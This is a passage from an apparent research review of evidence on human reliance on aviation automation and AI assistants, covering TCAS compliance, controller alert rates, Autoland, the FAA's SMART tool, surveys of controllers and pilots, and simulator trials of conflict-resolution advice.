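Even a perfect investigation describes only a flight that went wrong, so judging an aid's safety also requires knowing how often crews use it on other flights. Suppose, using invented figures, that crews were using an aid in 9 out of 10 accidents, but also use it on 99% of all flights. The accident rate with the aid would then be about one-eleventh of the rate without it. That comparison could mislead too if crews switch the aid off mainly in difficult conditions, when accidents are more likely anyway.

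Successful recoveries rarely get as much attention as accidents. Investigators studied Qantas 32 closely because an engine had exploded, but a pilot who notices a wrong mode and corrects it may leave no record. The evening before the Lion Air accident, a different crew had the same MCAS problem on the same aircraft. They cut the power to the trim motor and completed the flight. Their log entry did not mention the shaking control column or how they had regained control, so the mechanics and the next crew lacked information that might have prevented the accident.

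A review of many flights can partly make up for these gaps. In 2013 an FAA-sponsored working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*. The group examined 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and more than 700 reports from pilots. For more than 9,000 ordinary flights, it also had observers' cockpit notes, which most accident studies lack.

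The group found that pilots still had trouble with autopilot and autothrottle modes, and with flying by hand after the automation disengaged. The errors on Asiana 214 and Air France 447 were therefore not unique to those crews. It also found that pilots sometimes relied too much on the automation and were slow to intervene. But pilots regularly dealt with equipment faults, changes of plan and other people's mistakes before these became dangerous, and the group concluded that the aviation system depends on them doing so.

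The group chose accidents in which control of the flight path had played a part, so the review cannot show what share of all accidents involve automation. Pilots may also be more careful with an observer sitting behind them, which would bias the observations. Observers can count the errors that pilots make with automation and the problems that pilots catch, but not the accidents that automation prevented.

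## Records from automation and AI already in service

Radar recordings and alert logs cover the many days when a machine gave advice and no accident followed. They are good evidence of how pilots and controllers behave outside experiments. They are weaker evidence of whether a machine helps, because nobody chooses at random which crews or control rooms get it. The organisations that hold the records also decide which ones to publish.

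### How pilots respond to collision-avoidance orders

TCAS is a useful test of reliance because pilots have had to follow its orders since the Überlingen collision. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar recordings from Europe's busiest airspace to check whether they do. Both worked at EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe. They found 1,256 initial orders in more than nine million flight hours, or about one per 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one roughly every ten years.

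They first applied the industry's guidance strictly, comparing each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the order with the speed the order required. By this measure, pilots followed 38% of orders and flew in the opposite direction on 34%. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, repeated both figures and called the trend alarming.

Many of the "opposite" responses probably came from pilots who were obeying but had not finished the manoeuvre. The international standard allows a pilot five seconds to react, followed by a manoeuvre that changes vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS orders it to level off. After eight seconds, a pilot who meets the standard exactly has been manoeuvring for three seconds, and the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. The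 strict method can count this as an "opposite" response.

Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method, which compares each aircraft with what a standard pilot could have achieved by that moment.

| Response | Strict method, 8 seconds | Strict method, 12 seconds | Allowing for reaction time, 8 seconds | Allowing for reaction time, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
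| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| No marked response | Not separated | Not separated | 9% | 6% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The second method is fairer, and it reduces the most alarming figure to almost nothing. But pilots still did poorly when TCAS told them to climb or descend rather than level off. Of 270 such orders, they followed 31% within eight seconds, responded too weakly to 39% and made no marked response to 23%. Of the 38 aircraft flying level when the order came, 24 had barely climbed or descended. Pilots did much better with level-off orders, which made up about two-thirds of the total. They followed 63% of these and made no marked response to only 4%.

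Radar timing is too coarse to judge a pilot's response in any individual case. The recordings update every four seconds, so an order may have begun up to four seconds before it appeared, which makes pilots seem to respond faster than they did. The tracking software also lags behind changes in vertical speed, which makes them seem slower.

The study did not examine why pilots failed to comply. EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' association, had earlier surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, the pilots reported not following 15% of orders, mainly because they could see the other aircraft. This share is lower than the radar figures suggest, but the two are compatible if pilots count a slow or weak response as following the order. Seeing the other aircraft does not fully explain the failures, because pilots also often failed to follow orders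 at high altitude, where aircraft close on each other faster and should be harder to see.

Non-compliance seems to reduce safety. Michalski and Drozdowski separately examined encounters in which the aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. In the seven cases where pilots followed an order to climb or descend, the average vertical separation was about 460 feet. In the 26 cases with no marked response, it was about 280 feet. Seven cases are very few, and pilots were not randomly assigned to follow the order or not. Some may have responded little because they saw that the other aircraft would miss them.

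TCAS may also be unable to give orders at all, a problem that is less visible. Over 14 days, 0.6% of about 122,000 airline flights spent at least five minutes at high altitude with TCAS in a mode that warns of traffic but issues no orders. Another 1.4% had TCAS switched off, out of service or not installed. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most crews in the warning-only mode had selected it by mistake. The display still shows surrounding traffic in that mode, so a crew could easily assume they had protection that they did not.

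Airbus describes one function that prevents unnecessary orders in congested airspace and another that helps crews fly the remaining ones. The first is possible because many level-off orders occur when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly toward a level where it was going to stop anyway. The second can have the autopilot fly the manoeuvre while the pilots monitor it. This should help with slow and weak responses, but it won't help a crew that has selected the wrong mode.

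### How often controllers' alerts are false

Controllers' alerting systems warn of conflicts between aircraft and of aircraft flying too low. They leave more to judgement than TCAS does, because the controller decides what to do about each alert.

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, measured how long alerts lasted at US facilities, how many drew a response from the controller and when the response came. From these they estimated the share that were nuisances:

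| Type of alert | En-route centres | Around airports |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert | 62% | 44% |
| Low-altitude warning | 91% | 61% |

These estimates are based partly on what controllers did, so a real alert that a controller wrongly ignored could be counted as a nuisance alert. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, an FAA report based on similar data, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts and that many alerts were very brief.

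Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, instead examined the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts and classed 47% of the alerts as false. That is far below the 98% in the earlier hypothetical example of base rates, probably because these alerts predict conflicts only a short time ahead.

More surprisingly, they found that facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation, even though false alerts are predicted to slow people's responses to real ones. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

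This is the best evidence from systems in service against the "crying wolf" effect, because it comes from working controllers and real traffic. But it compares facilities, which may also have differed in their traffic and staffing. It also mostly concerns controllers who were finding conflicts for themselves, and a controller who has already seen a conflict doesn't need to believe the alert. An alert matters most when the controller has missed the conflict, and such cases are too rare for a sample of 497 alerts to reveal much about them. The conflict at the Washington tower may have been one, at least in that the controller did not grasp how serious it was.

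If this explanation is right, false alerts do little harm as long as controllers keep scanning. They could do more harm once an assistant takes over the scanning, because controllers would then depend on the alerts. A centre's good record with today's alerts might therefore not carry over.

False alerts can also lead an organisation to disable a warning, regardless of whether controllers trust it. In August 1997 Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill while approaching Guam, killing 228 people. The FAA had restricted the low-altitude warning system there because of nuisance alerts, so it did not warn the controller. The NTSB listed the restriction among the contributing factors.

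### Machines that act without waiting

Some safety systems avoid the problem of slow or mistaken responses by acting on their own. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The software compares the aircraft's projected path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot does nothing until the last moment when recovery is possible, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot can override it at any time.

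Engineers designed the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to do no harm first, stay out of the pilot's way second, and avoid the ground third. The system therefore waits longer to pull up than an attentive pilot would, which keeps unwanted activations rare. It flies the recovery itself because a warning alone would not help an unconscious pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot blacked out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system began pulling the F-16 out of its dive while an instructor in another aircraft was shouting at the student to recover.

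Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16 and helped develop the system, credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The company has an interest in a high count, but the claim is more convincing than most statistics without a control group. When an aircraft is seconds from the ground and its pilot is unconscious, it is fairly clear that it would otherwise have crashed. The count would be less reliable for pilots who were conscious and might have pulled up a moment later. It also doesn't show whether pilots fly closer to the ground because they have the system.

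Garmin, a US maker of cockpit electronics, designed its emergency Autoland system for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. Someone aboard can press a button to activate it, or it can activate itself. It then chooses an airport, flies there, radios controllers in a synthetic voice, lands and stops the engines.

Garmin confirmed the first use of Autoland in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. The aircraft, a twin-engine King Air, had received the equipment only that February, according to King Air Magazine. McMillin reported in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* that it lost cabin pressure rapidly after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots aboard. Autoland engaged and landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

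The pilots had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. Early reports that they had been incapacitated were wrong, as were the system's automatic radio messages to controllers, which announced a pilot incapacitation. The software had nevertheless detected a real danger and responded safely.

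The pilots' decision to leave the system on was also deliberate reliance. Their operator, Buffalo River Aviation, explained that they faced cloud, icing and mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and could not keep some of the system's help while doing the rest themselves. Their choice was reasonable, but a system that let them share the work might have given them a better option.

One successful landing is too little evidence to estimate a success rate. A failed landing would also become public, because investigators would examine the wreck. But the public may never hear about cases where a system activates needlessly and the pilot cancels it. Anyone judging how well the software recognises an emergency would need those cases.

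All these systems act alone only when time has nearly run out or the operator may be unable to act. Their records are therefore weak support for letting an AI assistant issue routine clearances, a job it would do thousands of times a day and that the operator could usually do.

### SMART and the planning of traffic flows

The largest AI system now entering American air traffic management is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), a cloud-based tool for planning traffic hours or days ahead, before flights leave the gate. The FAA announced the 12-year, $875 million contract with the software company Air Space Intelligence on 22 June 2026.

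The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes the two linked products that the contract covers. Flow Management Data and Services will become the main software of the FAA's national Command Center, where managers balance traffic against the capacity of airports and airspace. SMART, an add-on to it, predicts where flights will exceed that capacity and suggests changes to routes and timings.

SMART bases its predictions on airline schedules, weather forecasts, airport capacity, airspace conditions and other constraints. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) puts the number of data streams at roughly 200. Suppose, hypothetically, that airlines have scheduled 35 flights an hour along a route where storms will leave room for only 25. SMART should show the excess early enough for the FAA and the airlines to agree on later departures or other routes for the remaining ten. Without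 the forecast, crews might learn of the problem while taxiing or in the air. SMART keeps updating its forecasts and recommendations during the day.

The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes SMART as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems and leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA writes that SMART identifies "potential conflicts", which here mostly means clashes between schedules and capacity, not two aircraft about to lose separation. SMART would not have changed the conflict alert in the Washington tower, for example.

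The FAA started using SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026. Lawmakers sought a pause in that first stage, but seven weeks later the agency was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 US en-route centres (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). The lawmakers were concerned about testing and oversight, according to Ryan (2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).

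*Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) reported that other critics think SMART won't solve bigger problems with air traffic control. Smoother planning can spread the work out, but it doesn't increase the number of trained controllers. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy argued in June that the government was already replacing radars, radios and telecommunications lines, but that passengers would see a real improvement only if flight management changed too. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said the software would also ease controllers' workload. Airlines for America, which represents large US carriers, called the programme an encouraging step.

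On 13 November, two days after news of the extension, the FAA stopped departures nationwide. *FAA SMART AI Nationwide* (Thakker, 2026) reports that Air Space Intelligence, which supplies SMART, denied that it was the cause. Neither the timing alone nor the supplier's denial is strong evidence of whether SMART was responsible. An FAA account of which systems failed, and in what order, would be better evidence.

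Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which draws on a report by Ars Technica, gives one result from the first weeks. SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights since 21 September, or three or four a day, and each saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The total savings were about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons.

These savings are welcome but small, and they are hard to interpret without knowing what the FAA compared them with. If it compared the new routes with the ones airlines originally filed, controllers might have given some of the flights a shortcut anyway. The average also covers only flights that SMART helped to reroute, and other flights could have lost time if the new routes made their airspace busier. It would be fairer to switch the recommendations on and off on randomly chosen days and compare delays across all flights,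 along with controllers' workload. The FAA could have done this while SMART was in use in only one area, but it will be harder now that the tool covers the whole country.

The first seven weeks also fell in autumn, so they missed the summer thunderstorms and the worst of the winter weather, when planners most need good forecasts and an AI system's errors would probably do the most harm.

SMART's errors should be less dangerous than a wrong clearance because people have more time to correct them. But if SMART underestimates the traffic through a sector, and supervisors have planned their staffing around the forecast, the controller there will have too many aircraft and too little help. A shared forecast could also make errors harder to notice. The FAA and the airlines have planned from different data, which the FAA regards as a weakness and which does cause delays. But when two forecasts disagree,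 someone has a reason to check which is wrong. If everyone plans from SMART, they may all make the same mistake.

### Aimee and ARGOS

Aimee, from the Canadian company Searidge Technologies, is an AI system that interprets images from airport cameras. In January 2019 NATS, the main British air traffic control provider, announced a trial of Aimee at Heathrow, where low cloud can hide the runways from the 87-metre tower even when the air below is clear. Controllers then rely on radar to tell when an aircraft has left the runway and allow extra time between landings, which reduces the airport's landing capacity by about 20%. Aimee was to monitor the runway through cameras below the cloud and alert the controller when it was clear. The controller would still decide whether the next aircraft could land.

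The most important figure for safety is how often Aimee reports a clear runway when an aircraft is still on it. NATS sensibly planned to look for such errors by studying more than 50,000 arrivals without using the output to control traffic. But even if 50,000 arrivals produced no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 17,000, at 95% confidence. Heathrow handles roughly 650 landings a day, so if controllers used Aimee for all of them, that rate would mean one false report about every 26 days. Controllers would probably catch some of these on radar. The announcement included the capacity at stake but no error rate, which is a common omission when an organisation publicises its own trial.

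EUROCONTROL is developing a system called ARGOS for its centre at Maastricht, which controls the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. The centre's current tools can detect conflicts. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a future system that would also show the controller the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones, and carry them out by itself under certain conditions, such as at night.

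According to a presentation from the Maastricht centre, the idea began with the quiet hours between 1 and 3 a.m. The developers wanted to fully automate basic traffic and find other ways to support controllers when traffic was complex. An experimental version followed simple rules. If the path was free of conflicts, it sent each flight directly to the point where it would leave the sector, and had it climb as early and descend as late as possible.

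Automating the quiet hours first limits the harm a wrong decision could do, because fewer aircraft are nearby. But the controller on duty might not be following the traffic closely enough to take over when the system cannot handle a situation. In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx distinguishes automation that speeds up human decisions and is developed closely with its users from automation that makes decisions while operators monitor it. Hendrickx associates the second kind with too little attention to operators' needs. A night system that acts alone could have the same problem unless the centre decides in advance what the controller does while it runs.

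ARGOS was not yet operational in January 2026, and later documents suggest that engineers were still building it. In *Provision of time-based support for the Human Machine Interface (HMI) Programmer services* (2026), a call for tenders that closed on 22 June, EUROCONTROL sought a programmer with experience of large operational displays and safety standards to work on the project. Its *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026) records another programming contract, signed on 23 July with an estimated value of about €510,000.

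## Fieldwork and surveys among controllers and pilots

A radar recording can show that a pilot responded weakly to a TCAS order, but not why. To learn how pilots and controllers decide when to rely on a machine, researchers have to watch them at work or ask them.

### In two British operations rooms

For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) watched controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions, averaging an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. Their work is part of Project Bluebird, in which the air traffic provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing AI agents to control traffic. The project would benefit from a finding that controllers can work with these agents, but the researchers also report reasons for caution.

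British controllers work in watches, teams that share the same shift pattern. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) found that controllers adjust how they work to suit the colleague beside them. They leave more unsaid with an experienced colleague whose style they know, and take shortcuts that get aircraft through the sector faster and on less fuel. They make their intentions explicit and work more formally with someone unfamiliar or newly qualified, though they still trust that person to be competent because they trust the training and qualifying process. They also keep track of how busy their colleagues are, so they know when someone is free to help.

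An AI agent would probably start out like the unfamiliar colleague. Controllers might coordinate with it formally and lose some of the time that shortcuts save. It might also interrupt an overloaded controller if it could not detect the overload.

Controllers get to know their tools in a similar way. One recalled that whenever they wanted to climb an aircraft, a tool flagged many potential conflicts, at least half of which "were never conflicts". They said users had to become good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another controller said that about 90% of what a tool did was "spot on", but had learned to be careful in situations where they had been caught out before. Both figures are impressions rather than measured error rates, though the first is close to the 47% of conflict alerts that Wickens, Rice and colleagues classed as false in American radar data.

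Procter and Rouncefield call this pattern "trust contours", meaning that a controller trusts the same tool more in some situations than in others. It closely resembles what Lee and See call specificity. Controllers learn this from one another by watching which levels and shortcuts their colleagues use and discussing the reasons. Different watches also use the same equipment differently, so a trial with one watch may not predict how another will use a new assistant.

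Comparing two tools can expose an error when they use different information. Conflict detection in upper airspace, for instance, works from the clearances that controllers have issued. If a crew mishears a clearance and climbs through the assigned level, the forecast could still look safe while the radar display shows the aircraft climbing too high. But if an AI agent used the same faulty data as the other tools, their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

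The two researchers conclude that AI tools need not be perfectly dependable, as long as controllers can recognise where the tools are weak. That is plausible for faults that recur in familiar situations, but less reassuring for a machine-learning system whose failures are rare and follow no obvious pattern, or whose weaknesses change with each update. Fieldwork can also miss errors, because controllers can describe only the ones they noticed.

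The controllers were also describing tools that do less than an AI agent would. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that today's tools identify potential conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do. Controllers' skill at judging warnings may not carry over to judging a finished decision.

### Supervising an agent or taking its advice

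Procter and Rouncefield describe two ways of using an agent. The agent could control the sector while a controller supervises and steps in if a proposed action seems inappropriate, or the controller could stay in control and accept or reject the agent's recommendations.

The researchers worry that controllers who supervise an AI agent could lose their skills. British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their qualification, which is 7 to 14 spells at the screen if each lasts one or two hours. The researchers suggest that rotating roles, continued hands-on controlling and training in the agent's methods and limits might help.

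Even if supervising an agent did not count towards the 14 hours, the rule could miss a decline in skill among controllers who take recommendations. Someone who accepts nearly every suggestion would still be controlling traffic, but would rarely work out a solution themselves. Thinking skills fade without practice, so regulators might need to require some hours without recommendations. The controllers' federation IFATCA (2025) has a related provisional policy opposing licences that authorise controllers to work "based solely on the automation".

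In workshops for *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié and Kebir (2026) asked expert controllers which tasks they would accept an assistant taking on as conditions change, when it should take them, how far ahead it should show its plans and how much it should explain. Their design limits the assistant to supporting functions, shows who is responsible for each task and keeps explanations short.

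Experienced controllers may prefer less explanation than researchers expect. In interviews for *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, they were hesitant about AI-generated solutions because they feared losing time and control. They also said the algorithms did not fully capture their strategies, such as spreading delays and detours across several flights. They ultimately preferred BlackBox, a tool that gave one clear solution, to HeatMap, a visual display they thought could clutter the screen. Students were open to both. Explanations that help engineers inspect a system may therefore distract controllers who are managing traffic.

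### What surveys of professionals found

EASA surveyed 231 aviation professionals over three weeks ending in January 2024. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports that 76% of respondents worked directly with AI systems and 17% worked for national aviation authorities. The respondents' profile does not separate pilots and controllers from engineers and others. EASA recruited respondents through its own AI community and online channels, so they do not represent the profession as a whole.

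Respondents read eight imaginary scenarios and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. Four scenarios are especially relevant to AI assistants:

- **Abandoning a landing.** The AI warns the pilots and automatically starts a go-around, which they can override.
- **Monitoring a pilot's body.** The AI uses physiological data to assess the pilot's workload. The trust question asked whether the data would stay private.
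- **Taking over after a cyberattack.** In 2035 an AI separates the traffic, and controllers intervene about once a year and practise in a simulator every three months. An attack disables it in heavy traffic.
- **Working with a digital controller.** The AI does the executive controller's job, and a human planner coordinates with neighbouring sectors.

Each table cell shows the percentage who answered positively (5 to 7), followed by the percentage who answered negatively (1 to 3). The rest chose the neutral 4.

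| Scenario | Comfort | Trust | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a landing | 60% / 24% | 59% / 26% | 50% / 34% |
| Monitoring a pilot's body | 48% / 40% | 37% / 44% | 52% / 35% |
| Taking over after a cyberattack | 32% / 53% | 37% / 49% | 33% / 49% |
| Working with a digital controller | 61% / 20% | 56% / 24% | 58% / 20% |

Berlenga interprets the low scores in the cyberattack scenario as concern about losing skills. But the questions were about respondents' "current skills" and whether they were ready to work without the AI. An engineer who has never controlled traffic would have good reason to answer no. The written comments are better evidence of the concern, since the most common request was for regular manual practice.

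The survey's overall average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, which EASA (2025) described in its press release as "cautious optimism". The report gives the scale's midpoint as 3.5, but it is 4, so the average was only slightly above neutral. The report also says that two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario, but its own count of 171 out of 231 is 74%. Respondents were less hostile than this figure suggests, because each person had eight chances to reject a scenario.

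In a follow-up to the digital controller scenario, the AI fails and two aircraft lose separation. When respondents had to choose one party to hold responsible, 34% chose the air traffic provider, 23% the AI's designer and only 13% the human planner. One respondent nevertheless feared that "any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine".

Surveys of pilots alone show similarly mixed views. Miller, Holley and colleagues (2025), in *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*, surveyed 220 pilots online between November 2024 and August 2025. Three-quarters were airline captains or first officers. When asked how much they trusted AI to assist with pilot tasks, 52% were positive, 29% neutral and 19% negative. A larger share (73%) thought AI could make accurate and timely decisions.

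The survey's introduction may have raised these figures because it emphasised terrain-warning equipment as an example of simple AI already in use. Pilots know that equipment well, and it only warns them. A respondent thinking of it could trust "AI" without trusting an assistant that recommends a route or flies an approach.

Pilots were much more negative when asked about removing a colleague. Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026) surveyed 125 active, former and trainee pilots for *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, and 81% rejected reduced crews. On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was 2.12 for having one pilot rest outside the cockpit during the cruise and 1.59 for having a single pilot throughout the flight. Pilots who trusted automation more tended to be more accepting (correlation 0.32), but trust accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in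 the rankings.

Kranich and colleagues found no significant link between acceptance and fear of job loss, and concluded that views of safety mattered more than career concerns. That conclusion goes further than their data. With 125 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.25 to 0.10, so there could still be a weak link. Their measure of job insecurity was also not very reliable, and pilots might be reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they were defending their jobs.

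### Stated trust and actual reliance

All these surveys measure what people say about a system, often one they have never used. They can reveal conditions operators will insist on, such as control over their physiological data, but they are a poor guide to whether someone will notice a wrong recommendation during a busy shift.

People may rely on a machine more or less than they say. Students in Skitka's study underestimated an aid's reliability, yet often followed its wrong instructions. Pilots reported disobeying fewer TCAS orders than radar recordings suggest.

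Experiments can measure trust and reliance separately. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* counted how often people accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice, and measured trust with a six-item questionnaire. An airline or control centre could do the same during simulator training to learn whether the operators who express the most trust are also the ones who miss the assistant's errors.

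### What the professional bodies want

IFATCA sees promise in using AI in air traffic control to make better predictions from large amounts of data and to process speech and images. Its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) suggests that researchers may expect too much of AI in the controller's core work of separating aircraft efficiently. IFATCA wants controllers to remain active in that work, with automation giving them recommendations and explanations. It would accept a tool that adds to workload only if the tool also brings tangible gains in safety and resilience.

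Like Bainbridge, IFATCA objects to what it calls the "left-over" approach, in which people are given whatever tasks designers have not automated. IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) also criticises the expectation that controllers will move from controlling traffic to monitoring it. Its slogan is "technology that makes us smarter – not smarter technology". In *The future of Air Traffic Management*, IFATCA complains that new tools have seldom delivered what was promised and that the industry has not decided what the controller's future role should be.

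Controllers' jobs and status depend on that decision, so IFATCA is not neutral. But it also belongs to the consortium developing CODA, the prototype that can handle some flights itself, so it does not simply oppose AI. It reasonably argues that controllers cannot be fully accountable for errors by opaque systems they had no say in designing, and that designers, manufacturers, regulators and providers should share responsibility.

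Pilots' organisations want stricter limits. In a December 2025 joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, argue that an AI system should only offer options, show how it selected them and how confident it is, and leave the pilot to choose and start any action. They say pilots must be able to override any automation that uses the system's output. They consider systems whose reasoning nobody can trace unsuitable for use on board or in air traffic control.

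The demand for options would rule out the automatic go-around in EASA's survey, which half of those who answered would accept. Options make sense when a crew has time to compare them, as when choosing an alternative airport. TCAS gives a single order because two aircraft may be seconds from colliding. A rule that distinguished urgent from less urgent decisions would be easier to defend.

Evidence that showing the AI's confidence helps is also weak. Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that transparency helped people judge advice but confidence information did not. The demand that engineers and regulators be able to trace a system's reasoning does not depend on these results, because investigators would need to trace it after an accident.

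The pilots' organisations also have a financial interest. They want AI developers to use pilots' data only with collective consent, and to compensate pilots collectively for its value. They also oppose smaller crews, and the ECA attributes the pressure to reduce crew sizes to "commercial interests", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Both sides' financial interests are a reason to check their safety claims, but do not make those claims wrong.

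### The argument from staffing and traffic

Supporters of more automation argue that there are too few people for the traffic. Modern Diplomacy's *Will AI Be Able to Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* reports that the FAA had 14,264 controllers in the 2024 fiscal year and hired another 1,811, but was still about 3,500 short. New recruits also take time to certify. After shortages grounded flights in October 2025, Fortune's *Air traffic control not place for AI aviation CEO says* (2025) described proposals to let controllers lean on AI and perhaps eventually to replace them. Patrick Arnzen, who runs a flight-training company, objected that controllers take years to develop their instincts and that AI could not react quickly enough. The objection about speed is the weaker one, since TCAS already issues orders within seconds.

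Supporters of reduced crews cite a forecast shortage of pilots, lower costs and more flexible scheduling. Airlines and air traffic providers would save money if each employee could do more, and manufacturers would have new systems to sell.

Providers do not necessarily want automation to replace controllers. NATS's *AAWG members stood together* (2026) describes new controller tools as increasingly important because demands on the network keep growing. But NATS's *The role of air traffic control in future airspace* (2026) calls controllers' "monitoring and intervention" essential even with modern navigation technology. In the magazine of CANSO, which represents air traffic providers, Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink of Austro Control argued that automation should give people time and clarity, and that humans should lead the recovery in an emergency. NATS and IFATCA agree that controllers should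 stay, but IFATCA is more wary of giving them a job that consists mainly of monitoring.

An assistant can relieve a shortage of controllers only if each controller handles more traffic with it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a controller can manage 12 aircraft alone and 18 with an assistant. A provider could then handle 36 aircraft with two controllers instead of three. If the assistant failed, each controller would have six aircraft too many. The provider could keep a third controller on standby, but would save little on staffing. Otherwise, it would have to show that two controllers could keep the aircraft apart while they reduced the traffic, which it could test safely only in a simulator.

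## Simulator trials of AI assistants for controllers

In a simulator, researchers can give a controller too much traffic, or switch off an assistant at a bad moment, without endangering anyone. Most trials of AI assistants are human-in-the-loop simulations, in which real controllers direct simulated aircraft while software or the researchers' staff play the pilots. The assistants tested so far mainly help with conflicts, either by recommending how to keep two aircraft apart or by giving the instructions themselves.

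### From a conflict to a recommendation

An assistant first has to detect the conflict. The simplest method assumes that both aircraft will keep flying straight at their present speeds. If r is the position of one aircraft relative to the other, and v is its relative velocity, the two will be closest after a time

t = −(r · v) / (v · v)

and the distance between them will then be the length of r + vt. If that distance is less than 5 nautical miles and the aircraft are at the same level, there is a conflict. More elaborate tools also allow for planned turns, climbs and wind.

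Take two aircraft at the same level, each flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. Aircraft A is heading east and aircraft B north. Their paths cross 80 miles ahead of A and 84 miles ahead of B. They will be closest in just over 10 minutes, at 2.8 miles apart, so they are in conflict.

The assistant then generates possible solutions and repeats the calculation for each one. These are some of the results if B turns immediately:

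| Turn by B | Closest distance (nautical miles) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | Conflict |
| 5° right | 2.2 | Conflict |
| 10° right | 7.3 | B passes in front of A |
| 5° left | 7.9 | B passes behind A |
| 10° left | 12.9 | B passes behind A after a longer detour |

A full search would also try turning A and changing levels, and would check every option against the surrounding traffic.

Next, the assistant ranks the options that work. If it looks for the smallest turn that keeps the aircraft at least 5 miles apart, it will recommend 5° left. A controller who prefers a margin of 10 miles would choose 10° left. Both turns are safe, and the choice depends on how much extra flying the larger margin is worth.

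Finally, the assistant shows its recommendation, for example as a line on the radar screen pointing along the new heading. Pham, Ali and colleagues argue in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems* that the controller must be able to accept, reject or modify the recommendation. Some trials have not let controllers do all three.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

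If controllers reject good advice because a machine solves conflicts differently than they do, they should be more willing to accept advice that matches their own methods. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) tested this with 16 professional controllers, without building an AI system.

Westin explains the method in *Strategic Conformance* (2017). Each controller first solved the same conflict four times without knowing it was repeated. In a later session, the researchers presented advice that supposedly came from automation. The advice was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different but also safe solution.

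Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they rejected 24% of the recommendations based on their own solutions (61 of 256), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*.

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) examined why controllers accept or reject automated advice, including whether they are biased against machines. Five experienced controllers received recommendations labelled as coming from either a controller or automation, and accepted 19 out of 20. Neither the label nor how closely a recommendation matched the controller's own solution made a visible difference to acceptance. In a questionnaire, the controllers still rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions under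 both labels were identical.

Another possibility was that controllers had not understood the advice. Nine trainees used two versions of a display showing which headings would cause a conflict. They found the reasons for recommendations easier to understand with the more detailed version, but were no more likely to accept the recommendations. They accepted 14 of 18 recommendations based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

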